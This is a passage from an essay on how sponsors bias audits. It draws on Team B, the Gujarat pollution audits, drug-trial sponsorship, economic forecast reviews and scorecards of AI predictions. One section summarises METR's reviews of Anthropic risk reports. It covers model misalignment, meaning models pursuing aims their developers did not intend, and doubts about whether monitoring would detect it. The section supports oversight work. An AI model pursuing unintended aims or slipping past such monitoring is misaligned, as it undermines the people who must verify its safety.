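Daniel Patrick Moynihan, also a Democrat, thought it reasonable to choose people who disagreed with the official estimators, since the review was meant to find out why the estimates had been so misleading. He pointed out that the same reasoning could have favoured the other side. In the late 1950s the agencies had wrongly expected the Soviet Union to race ahead in missiles (the "missile gap"), so a similar review in 1962 might have called for people who had doubted it. He also said that those who dislike a panel's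 findings will always call it unrepresentative. Committees tend towards agreement, and outsiders with a strong opposing view can force them to defend positions they have stopped examining.

That is a persuasive reason to invite critics, but Moynihan assumes the estimates were misleading, which a retrospective audit is supposed to determine. Much like the friendly auditor described earlier, a panel of committed critics would reach its conclusion almost regardless of the facts, so that conclusion should barely change anyone's mind. The panel's arguments can still be useful, because if a critic shows that analysts ignored a Soviet military journal or miscounted a missile, others can check the claim regardless of who made it.

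Malcolm Wallop, a Republican, objected that the committee had declined to judge whether Team A or Team B was right about the Soviet Union. He thought it "logically impossible" to assess the quality of opposing arguments without making that judgment, and wrote that a good estimate is above all an accurate one.

He was half right, because the committee could show that Team B's finding was predictable without knowing what Soviet leaders intended. A panel that would have found underestimation in any year will be correct in the years when there was some, so its finding can be true and still be worthless as evidence. But Wallop also warned that judgments of substance, turned away at the front door, "often come in through the windows". The committee made such a judgment when it said that Team B had made "some valid criticisms" of the estimates, since calling a criticism valid requires taking a view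 on the subject.

Pipes goes further than either senator, arguing that a statement is true or false whatever the speaker's motives. Nobody, he says, would accuse a doctor who diagnoses a terminal illness of wishing the patient harm; at most, one would seek a second opinion. But the public couldn't get a second opinion on Team B's report, because the government kept it secret and details reached the press only through leaks. People who can't examine the evidence have to consider how the auditor was likely to behave.

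Pipes applied the same test when the Senate committee audited his own work, and his complaint was fair and much like the committee's complaint about Team B. He objected that the Senate draft's main author was a recently retired CIA employee who later went back to the agency, and that no one from Team B had been invited to testify. He, Nitze and Graham got a chance to read and rebut the draft, and the committee made changes.

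### Who turned out to be right

Moynihan proposed settling the dispute by an objective standard, how well each line of argument had predicted events. In 1978 he thought the official estimates had largely failed that standard and that Team B's approach was more likely to succeed, but later evidence has counted against Team B.

Raymond Garthoff, a former State Department official, concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the 1976 estimate proved wrong, and that its specific corrections always enlarged the threat. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the Soviets had 235. It expected a mobile missile-defence system that never appeared. It criticised the agencies for predicting that one mobile ICBM programme would stay small, but the Soviet Union deployed none of those missiles. It also saw no sign that civilian economic needs were holding back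 Soviet strategic forces. Soviet leaders were cutting the growth of military spending at the time, and they held that growth down for nine years.

Team B even considered it ominous that American intelligence had found no Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound. If an auditor counts both finding a weapon and failing to find one as evidence of danger, the search can't change the auditor's mind.

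Garthoff has strong opinions about Team B, which he describes as an effort to push "hard-line views", and his verdict favors the CIA. His conclusions about Soviet intentions are less secure than the bomber figures, which don't depend on his sympathies. He concedes that no one can fully settle whether Soviet leaders thought they could win a nuclear war, although he sees no evidence that they did. Pipes still maintained in 1986 that they believed it, and suggested that they had stopped boasting about it only because of the publicity over Team B.

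The agencies' own record is more instructive than the contest between the two teams. The figures below show what the agencies forecast and what the Soviet Union did. They come from Garthoff and from an April 1989 CIA review that he includes among his documents.

| Date of estimate | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Up to 400 ICBMs by mid-1964 | 209 |
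| October 1964 | 400–700 ICBMs by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 ICBMs by mid-1976 | 1,601 |
| 1975 | Over 90% of missiles and bombers replaced by 1985 | Under 60% |
| 1985 | Nearly all ICBMs replaced within ten years | About 10% after more than a third of the period |

After the missile gap turned out to be imaginary, the agencies forecast too few missiles for most of the 1960s. Arms-control limits then made the number of missiles and bombers easy to predict, and attention moved to how quickly the Soviet Union would replace old weapons with better ones. The CIA's reviewers found that every estimate from 1974 to 1986 substantially overstated that pace. Of 17 weapon systems that the agencies had expected since 1970, they had dated ten too early, six correctly and one too late.

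So underestimates in the 1960s did give way to overestimates from the mid-1970s, although not for every weapon. In the mid-1970s, analysts assumed that each submarine-launched missile would carry about half as many warheads as the Soviet Union went on to deploy. They also expected the Soviet Union to introduce new missiles with several warheads much faster than it did. The two errors cancelled out, so the forecasts of total warheads looked excellent, and an auditor who checked only the total would have missed both mistakes.

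The reviewers also found a cause. Analysts had failed to anticipate the rapid Soviet build-up of the late 1960s, so they used its pace to predict later weapons deployments, which never came near that pace again.

The advisory board made a similar mistake. It knew that earlier estimates had been too complacent and assumed that the new ones were too. Garthoff reports that some of its members particularly criticised the estimates of 1974 and 1975 as too complacent, but those estimates already overstated the pace of modernisation. No one could have shown this in 1976, because forecasts for 1985 had not yet come due. Team B did not start the overestimates, which began two years before it met, but a panel whose members all thought the agencies too complacent was unlikely to notice them.

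A sponsor of an AI audit can easily make this mistake. Suppose it finds that forecasts made in 2021 expected too little progress, and appoints a panel of people who said so at the time. The panel will probably be right about 2021. But if the panel then tells the sponsor to raise current forecasts by the size of the old error, it assumes that forecasters have not corrected the error since. They may have already raised their forecasts, perhaps by too much. A sponsor makes the same assumption if it finds that earlier warnings exaggerated the harm and discounts today's warnings by the same amount.

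### Choosing a panel

The case supports having critics find faults and other people decide how much those faults matter. The Senate committee recommended that future panels be "broadly representative" and that those who commission them monitor the procedures more strictly. It opposed one-sided panels "whether 'hard' or 'soft'". By the same reasoning, neither people who have long warned of AI catastrophe nor people who have long mocked the warnings should write an audit's verdict alone, but both should have a chance to criticize the draft. The two groups could also design the audit together, which is called adversarial collaboration.

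A sponsor can test a proposed panel before appointing it by asking every candidate, including the chair, to write down which finding they expect and how confident they are. If all ten candidates expect "not alarming enough" with 90% confidence, the sponsor already knows what finding to expect. Someone with a known position shouldn't both chair the panel and choose most of its members, as Pipes did by his own account. The panel should publish its disagreements instead of negotiating a common position. If the panel debates the forecasters, both sides should send people of similar standing or, better, argue in writing.

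These rules rest largely on one episode, and on a Senate inquiry whose authorship Pipes had reason to question. They also have drawbacks. A broad panel can agree on a text that commits it to very little. Pulcini relates that in 1969, after the head of the CIA included every agency's opinion in that year's estimate of Soviet strategic forces, a White House aide called the draft "a strenuous exercise in avoiding meaningful conclusions". Someone also has to decide which opinions are serious enough to represent, and a sponsor who makes that decision can use it to bias the panel.

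A range of opinion also doesn't guarantee that anyone on the panel is right. The agencies that produced the official estimates already held a broad spectrum of views, as the Senate committee stressed, and their estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. In October 1964, they forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 ICBMs in mid-1970. The Air Force dissented because it found the figure too low, and forecast 600 to 900. The actual number was 1,371, so a panel balanced between the two camps would have included no one whose forecast was close.

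## Who pays, who grants access and who may edit the report

A sponsor that appoints auditors usually also pays them, decides which records they can read and sees their report before the public does. Each of these powers can bias the finding towards what the sponsor already believes, even if the sponsor never tells anyone to cheat.

### Influence without instructions

Suppose an audit firm does one job a year for a sponsor that rehires it 90% of the time after a welcome report and 60% of the time after an unwelcome one. A firm that always writes welcome reports can expect nine more contracts (0.9 / 0.1). If it writes one unwelcome report and then goes back to welcome ones, it can expect six (0.6 × 10), so the unwelcome report costs it an average of three years' fees. The firm has this incentive to please the sponsor even if nobody mentions it. A firm that can never work for the sponsor again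 loses no future fees from it by being candid.

Money can also shift audit conclusions when no auditor changes a finding to please the sponsor. Suppose a sponsor thinks AI warnings were exaggerated and hires ten honest firms. Five tend to settle doubtful cases in favour of the people who gave the warnings, and five tend to settle them against. The sponsor renews the contracts of the firms whose work it finds convincing, so after a few years it mostly employs the second five.

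An auditor who takes no money from the sponsor still needs its records. If a company holds the only copies of its old internal forecasts and test results, the auditor has to ask for them and may not know what to ask for. The company may never formally refuse, but a file can arrive late, or the one employee who understands it can be busy until after the deadline. An auditor who will need the company's help again next year has a reason not to complain.

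Most sponsors also get to check a draft for mistakes. This is sensible because they often know the facts best, but they check most carefully the passages they dislike. Suppose a draft contains 20 errors, ten that make past predictions look too alarming and ten that make them look not alarming enough. A sponsor who believes the predictions were too alarming spots the second ten. The auditor corrects them, which makes the report more accurate but leaves ten errors that all support the sponsor's view.

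Most people read only the summary. Whoever writes it can put half of a mixed finding in the first line and the other half in an appendix.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Ordinary audits make it hard to tell how much these incentives matter, because nobody knows what a disinterested auditor would have found. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers could measure the truth separately. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which the researchers ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Many factories there had to commission a yearly environmental audit, and each chose and paid its own auditor.

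The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half of them at random and changed the rules of their audits in four ways:

1. Each plant got an auditor at random and could not choose another.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements and leave a modest profit.
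3. Engineers from independent technical colleges went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements (a back-check).
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

The remaining plants kept the old system, and engineers took readings there too so that the researchers could check how accurate it was.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot from their chimneys. According to the engineers' readings, 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, as one would expect if the auditors had started with the answer and written down a plausible number.

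These two percentages imply that a clean report was weak evidence that a plant was within the limit. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, they cleared at least 52 of every 59 plants over the limit, or 88%. If they also cleared every plant within the limit, a clean report was at most 100/88, or about 1.14, times as likely for a plant within the limit as for one over it. That is at most slightly higher than the ratio of about 1.1 for the invented friendly auditor at the start of this reference.

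Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Firms that audited plants under both systems during the same period also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference can't be explained by more honest firms ending up in the new system. Actual pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at the plants under the new rules, or about a fifth of the typical spread in the readings. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator punished extreme violations most severely.

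Anyone copying the scheme has to copy all of it. Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so nobody can tell from the main results whether back-checks would have worked while the factories still paid, or whether central payment would have worked without back-checks.

Parts of the scheme carry over quite well to audits of AI predictions. A second team can regrade a random fifth of the predictions without seeing the first team's grades, much as the engineers repeated the readings. A fund supported by several companies or foundations can pay the auditors. The reform should help whichever answer the sponsor expects, since an auditor hired by a foundation that wants to find danger has the same reason to please its client as one hired by a factory that wants to look clean.

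Other parts of the Gujarat scheme would work less well for AI audits. An engineer can measure soot again, but a second person grading the prediction "AI will transform programming" has no instrument and may share the first grader's opinions. Random assignment also needs a large pool of qualified auditors. Gujarat had one, but only a few organisations can test an advanced AI model, and many of their staff know one another. The state also required the factories to let auditors in, whereas most sponsors of AI audits can choose not to have an audit.

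### Sponsors and drug trials

Medicine provides many more cases than Gujarat, but weaker evidence about causes. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane systematic review, covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 other studies favoured the product, about 64 of every 100 manufacturer-sponsored studies would.

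That excess has at least two possible explanations, and they differ in how much a reader should trust a favourable study. Suppose half of the drugs tested really work, and independent studies favour a drug 80% of the time when it works and 20% of the time when it doesn't. Half of those studies will be favourable. Sponsors could reach 63.5%, which is 1.27 times as many, by raising the rate of false favourable results from 20% to 47%. A favourable study would then be only 1.7 times as likely for a drug that works as for one that doesn't, instead of 4 times. But sponsors could also reach 63.5% with unbiased studies that have the original 80% and 20% rates, if they were better at picking drugs and 72.5% of theirs worked. The risk ratio is the same in both cases, so it can't show which explanation is right.

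Lundh and colleagues lean towards bias as the explanation, and two of their other results support this. First, the flaws covered by the usual checklist for trials, such as failing to assign patients to treatments at random, did not explain the difference between sponsored and other studies. Second, the written conclusions agreed with the results less often in sponsored studies than in others (risk ratio 0.83, from six papers). Sponsors' skill at picking good drugs would explain better results, but not this lower agreement.

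Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, went further in the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017), calling the evidence that industry funding biases results "definitive". She and her colleagues suggested that sponsors may bias results through how they frame questions and design studies. For example, a manufacturer might compare its drug with too small a dose of a rival. A reviewer using a checklist would find little wrong, because the trial would be properly randomised and the arithmetic correct.

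Sound methods aren't enough for an AI audit if the sponsor picked the comparison. An auditor can grade 200 predictions correctly after the sponsor has chosen the decade's most frightened forecaster as the benchmark for "too alarming". The size of the effect in drug research doesn't carry over, because a drug company wants one answer and sells a product that depends on it, while sponsors of AI audits want different answers from one another, and some would lose money if an auditor confirmed what they believe. There are also far too few AI audits to calculate a similar ratio.

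### Four audits of economic forecasts

Economic forecasters have more experience with audits of past predictions than anyone in AI. Their institutions publish numerical forecasts several times a year and have tried quite different arrangements for auditing them.

The Bank of England has twice asked a former Federal Reserve official to review its forecasting. In 2012, after inflation had exceeded the Bank's forecasts for several years, its board, the Court, chose David Stockton, the Fed's former chief forecaster. In July 2023, after inflation had peaked at 11%, the Court chose Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chair, who reported in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024).

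The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, has a permanent Independent Evaluation Office that examined the fund's forecasts in 2014. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility produces the official forecasts for the government's budget and must by law evaluate them every year.

| Audit | Who appoints the auditor | Access | Test for bias | Main finding | Publication |
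|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockton, 2012 | The Bank's Court | Policymakers, staff and internal papers | Compared errors with those of outside forecasters | Growth forecasts too high and inflation forecasts too low since the financial crisis | The Bank published it |
| Bernanke, 2024 | The Bank's Court | Policymakers, staff and internal papers, with help from the Bank's own evaluation unit | Compared errors with those of other central banks and outside forecasters | Large recent errors, but similar to other forecasters'; poor software and models | The Bank published it, with a response |
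| IMF evaluation office, 2014 | The IMF's Executive Board appoints the office's director | Staff and most internal documents | Tested whether errors averaged zero, for different countries and situations | Mostly unbiased, but too optimistic about growth in recessions and in some large loan programmes | The office's rules presume publication unless the Board objects |
| Office for Budget Responsibility, yearly | Nobody; the forecasters grade themselves | Their own records, and a legal right to government information | Compares errors with those of earlier official forecasts and outside forecasters | Repeatedly expected too much growth in productivity | The law requires it |

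Neither of the Bank of England's reviewers gave it a flattering report. According to Central Banking's *What is forecasting for?*, Bernanke found "significant shortcomings" in the Bank's main model and thought its cumbersome process could produce a forecast that nobody involved believed. The Bank published his 12 recommendations in full. In its response the same day, the Bank of England (2024) said it was "delighted" that he had agreed to do the review on its behalf. A sponsor that appoints the auditor, supplies the records and publishes the result can therefore still get serious criticism, probably more readily if the auditor is eminent enough not to need another contract.

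Critics complained more about what the Bank of England had asked. Climate Econometrics' *The Bernanke Review Overview and Data* quotes a remit about "the appropriate approach to forecasting" in times of great uncertainty, which concerns future methods more than past mistakes. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* points out that the Bank had badly underestimated the energy crisis's effect on inflation, and that the review left out important issues. Robert Wood of Pantheon Macroeconomics called the review "a huge missed opportunity" in one of the economists' reactions that Aikman and Barwell collected in *The Bernanke Review*.

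Bernanke's mild verdict on accuracy may still have been right, and dismissing it because the Bank commissioned it would have been a mistake. A formal test in *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were accurate by common benchmarks, despite the large recent errors.

The IMF's evaluators found no general bias in the growth forecasts that accompanied the fund's loans, but the forecasts tended to be too optimistic in high-profile cases where the fund lent exceptionally large sums. A high growth forecast makes such a loan easier to justify. The fund's staff usually corrected the optimism at the first review of the programme, after lending had begun. An auditor who averaged all the loans would have missed this, so a sponsor that wants to know whether it influenced the forecasts should ask for a separate result on the cases where it had most at stake.

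These evaluators also have the strongest protection of the three outside auditors. Their director serves a fixed term and can't take a staff job at the IMF afterwards, so the director can't hope for more work there. Management can comment on a report, but its comments appear alongside the text and don't change it. Still, when the evaluators examined the fund's handling of the euro crisis in 2016, they could not find some sensitive documents and could not always establish who had made a decision. This was partly because staff had prepared papers outside the normal channels and never filed them, so a right to see every file did not help.

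The Office for Budget Responsibility looks the least independent, since its staff evaluate their own forecasts and the Treasury funds them. But it has to publish an evaluation every year, so ministers can't order one only when the forecasts look bad or cancel it when they look good. The Bank's two reviews, like the Iraq inquiries, came only after failures. The law also requires an outside review of the office's work at least every five years. Its forecasters repeatedly predicted a recovery in productivity that didn't come, and they were slow to stop even though the yearly evaluations had shown the error many times.

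### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Audits of AI companies are newer, and their terms still change from month to month. The best documented are by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR then reviewed the part about misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. METR was checking a claim about July 2026 rather than an old forecast, but it was in the same position as a retrospective auditor because the company it was judging held nearly all the evidence.

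Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and the reviewers thought these made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

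The public version made the monitoring look better than it was, and readers know this only because METR told them. They still can't see the examples to judge whether METR interpreted them correctly.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. METR made some minor changes after Anthropic commented, but kept all its conclusions. This counts in Anthropic's favour, since a company willing to suppress criticism would have had good reason to use its veto here. However, outsiders can't see how often a company uses a veto. If a company allows three critical reviews and blocks a fourth, the public sees only the first three, and the company appears to tolerate criticism.

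METR (2026) had worked under different terms a few weeks earlier, when it assessed the model Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an employee and ten working days of access to the model. METR wrote a summary without pay, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version. Readers of such a summary can't tell which sentences Anthropic wrote, although they know METR accepted all of them.

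METR (2026) had handled drafts better in May. It found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and Anthropic agreed to revise the report. METR published both its original review and its updated one, each with an appendix on how the two differed, so anyone can see what changed after Anthropic responded.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it would let evaluators see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company supplied equipment and office space but kept the right to require some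 redactions.

The first large result came on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and reading internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

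Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. But the new terms gave METR the right to disclose any redactions and whether a finding depended on them. METR used that right and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the estimate, but they know how much of it they have to take on trust.

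The same project shows how a company's summary of its own work can leave out uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public sentence fairly reported the central estimate but left out nearly all the doubt about it. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning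 threshold.

It is unclear which answer Anthropic would have wanted. A company that sells AI has reason to prefer a finding of low risk. But when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, he named the acceleration of AI research as his first concern. A company can also benefit when investors hear that its models are improving quickly. An evaluator eager to please Anthropic could have erred in either direction, so a company's influence doesn't necessarily make AI look safer.

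### Whether an unpaid auditor is independent

METR takes no payment from Anthropic, although the company gave METR free use of its models for the assessment. METR therefore avoids the financial pressure that the Gujarat factories put on their auditors, but it still depends on companies for access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR itself said its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Halfway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not reached any conclusion about this, so there is no sign that Anthropic was hiding a bad result, but the company could end that part of the audit on its own.

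SE Gyges, a newsletter writer, thinks these problems are disqualifying. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that the two organisations are too close socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. One member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

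Gyges is right about authority. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic is harder to settle from the published record. In at least two reviews, METR told Anthropic that its arguments were inadequate, so it probably doesn't approve whatever it receives. But those reviews can't show whether METR would have been harsher without the friendships, just as Butler's or Bernanke's criticisms of the institutions they examined can't show what a stranger would have written.

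In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so evaluators can't verify a company's claims the way an accountant verifies a balance. In her view, the field can't develop standards if it has to rely on judgments that outsiders can't inspect. Her argument applies less to an audit of old predictions, since most forecasts and many outcomes are already public. It applies fully when the auditor needs a company's internal test results to judge whether a past warning was right.

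Back-checks are a partial solution when the evidence has to stay secret. A second evaluator, whom the company did not choose, could read the same redacted material, reach a conclusion before seeing the first evaluator's, and publish whether the two agree. Readers would then have more than one organisation's word to rely on. The second review would cost more and expose the secrets to more people, and it would fail if both evaluators came from the same small circle.

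### Terms to agree before the work starts

A sponsor can use the contract to give up much of its influence. It can deposit the whole fee with a third party at the start and agree not to hire the same auditor again for several years. However, a new auditor works more slowly than one who already knows the company's records, and the field has so few auditors that the sponsor may run out of them.

The auditor should publish a list of the records it requested and which of them it received, with dates. Companies will sometimes have good reasons to refuse a request, and they can give those reasons in the list. If the sponsor drops part of the audit, the auditor should say when, and whether the sponsor had seen any results by then.

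The sponsor should be able to correct factual errors and remove genuine secrets, but not edit conclusions or block publication. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that companies will sometimes accept this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part without the right to approve the report, although METR's earlier agreements had required approval. A report on four companies may also be easier to protect than one on a single company, because a company that withdrew would stand out. The auditor should also write the summary and publish the sponsor's comments on the draft alongside its own replies, as the IMF's evaluators do with management's comments.

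Of these terms, only random assignment, central payment and back-checks are supported by a randomised experiment, which tested them as a package. Support for the others comes from experience at a few institutions, and no one has tested whether a list of refused records makes companies refuse less. Someone also has to enforce the terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

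## Choosing which predictions to grade

Even an auditor with a guaranteed fee and full access has to choose which predictions to grade, because people have made far more predictions about AI than anyone could check. The sampling frame the auditor chooses can determine the finding before grading starts.

Suppose 100 people each made one forecast about AI, and 40 forecasts turned out too high, 40 too low and 20 right, so the group as a whole leaned neither way. Newspapers quoted 30 of the forecasts, most of them too high, because dramatic claims make better headlines. Another 40 appeared only in a formal survey, which also reached people with nothing exciting to say, and hardly anyone read the remaining 30.

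| | Too high | Too low | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted in newspapers | 24 | 4 | 2 | 30 |
| Given in the survey | 8 | 24 | 8 | 40 |
| Hardly read | 8 | 12 | 10 | 30 |
| All forecasts | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |

An auditor who makes no grading errors will report that 80% of the quoted claims were too high, but that only 20% of the survey answers were too high and 60% were too low. A longer list wouldn't help, because a bigger sample reduces the effect of chance but not the effect of the selection rule. About 80% of 3,000 claims gathered from newspapers in the same way would still be too high.

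In this invented case, an auditor can correct for the newspapers' selection. They quoted 60% of the forecasts that were too high and 10% of the rest, so dividing each count of quoted forecasts by its rate recovers the original 40, 40 and 20. But in a real audit, nobody could learn those rates without first grading the whole pool.

The newspaper list is a good sampling frame for finding out whether newspaper readers got an exaggerated picture, but it becomes misleading when the sponsor uses it to claim that "AI forecasters" exaggerated.

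### Scorecards of recent forecasts

Real scorecards differ in much the same way. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs the "loudest public predictions about AI". On 15 August 2026 it listed 12 forecasts, of which five had a settled result and one was correct. The four misses all overestimated how quickly AI would advance. They were the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would soon outperform radiologists, Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and claims by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents joining the workforce and AI writing 90% of code.

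Formal forecasts from recent years, by contrast, have tended to underestimate AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters in 2021 badly underestimated progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and that forecasters in a follow-up contest for 2023 did so again. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results of a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for 2025. Their median forecasts were close on most of five benchmarks, but they expected a score of 62% on a cybersecurity test where the best model reached 82%. They also expected three leading AI companies to have annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. However, they overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

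The organisers recruited mainly through X and a newsletter, so these respondents were not a cross-section of experts. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every human task would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Their benchmark forecasts were not far too high, though a sponsor who expects alarmed people to exaggerate might have predicted that they would be.

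A third kind of frame includes every prediction one publisher has made. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous year's. By the 2026 edition, its authors had graded 69 predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The latest ten did worse than most earlier batches, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

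Because the frame is complete, the authors can't leave out an embarrassing prediction. But they still choose which predictions to make, and they grade their own work. They say they prefer to predict unlikely events, so a forecaster who stuck to safe predictions could easily score above 48% without knowing more about AI.

The Ledger's five settled forecasts are too few to separate skill from luck, whoever picked them. If each had had a 48% chance of coming true, one or none would have done so about 21% of the time. The two scorecards therefore don't show that famous people predict AI worse than the report's authors do.

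Even with a complete record, a sponsor can influence the result by choosing which predictions to grade. In a July 2026 breakdown by subject, the State of AI Report scored 75% with half credit on industry and 38% on investment. Its predictions from 2019 scored 75% and those from 2018 scored 44%, so moving the start date by a year changes the overall score. The breakdown included only three predictions about safety, far too few to show whether warnings of danger were exaggerated. The publisher also keeps a separate page of notable predictions. That page includes the full totals, but grading only the predictions listed there would give a flattering result.

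The success rate also doesn't show whether the errors were overpredictions or underpredictions. The authors attribute most misses to bad timing. In 2023, for example, they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, but this happened later. They also underpredicted in at least one case, when they wrongly expected investment in humanoid robots to tail off. An auditor asked about overprediction would have to review the misses and partial hits and record the direction of each error.

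Some lists contain only failures. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), for example, collects 44 claims made by 30 people between 1950 and 2025. Nobody can calculate an error rate from it without knowing the total number of predictions, because 44 misses out of 50 would be a far worse record than 44 out of 5,000.

The list's entry rule at least partly explains why 42 of the 44 claims were too optimistic about how soon AI would do something, though a sponsor might still be tempted to cite that pattern as evidence. A claim gets onto the list when its deadline passes and the thing hasn't happened, so a forecaster who expects an ability in 2030 and sees it arrive in 2023 has made a large error without missing a deadline. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes, for example, that experts in one survey expected AI to need years before it could write a high-school history essay, but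 ChatGPT did it within months.

Keenable's total also depends on how its compilers count. One version of the list has 44 predictions and another has six. The longer version counts every statement separately, so Musk appears six times. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, appears three times, yet the only forecast marked correct in the AI Forecast Ledger is his prediction that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

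Results vary just as much among sceptics. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu quotes Zitron, a commentator, calling Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, and points out that its revenue grew by 22% the following year. davegoldblatt (2026) used AI models to extract 2,218 testable claims from all 474 newsletter posts by another sceptic, Gary Marcus, and found him right more often than wrong on the claims that could be checked. The roboticist Rodney Brooks grades his own predictions. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, he explains that he published his dated predictions in 2018 because he saw an immense amount of hype. His list is complete and public, but he wrote it to counter exaggeration, so it probably covers the subjects where he expected to find some.

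### Older collections of AI predictions

Researchers ran into these problems well before ChatGPT. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 257 predictions going back to the 1950s. Two researchers had collected them for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI. Of these predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, most commonly 15 to 25 years ahead.

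Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced this finding to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, not whether that person was an expert, so the futurist Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake, which Grace could find because they had published their data.

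AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how that research group cleaned the database. The group removed duplicates, survey summaries and repeated statements by the same person within ten years, among other entries, which left 65 predictions. The median predicted date stayed at 2030, but the cleaning uncovered a one-sided recording rule. Kurzweil had bet the entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in conversation. The original database counted Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but, according to AI Impacts (2015), left out Kapor's.

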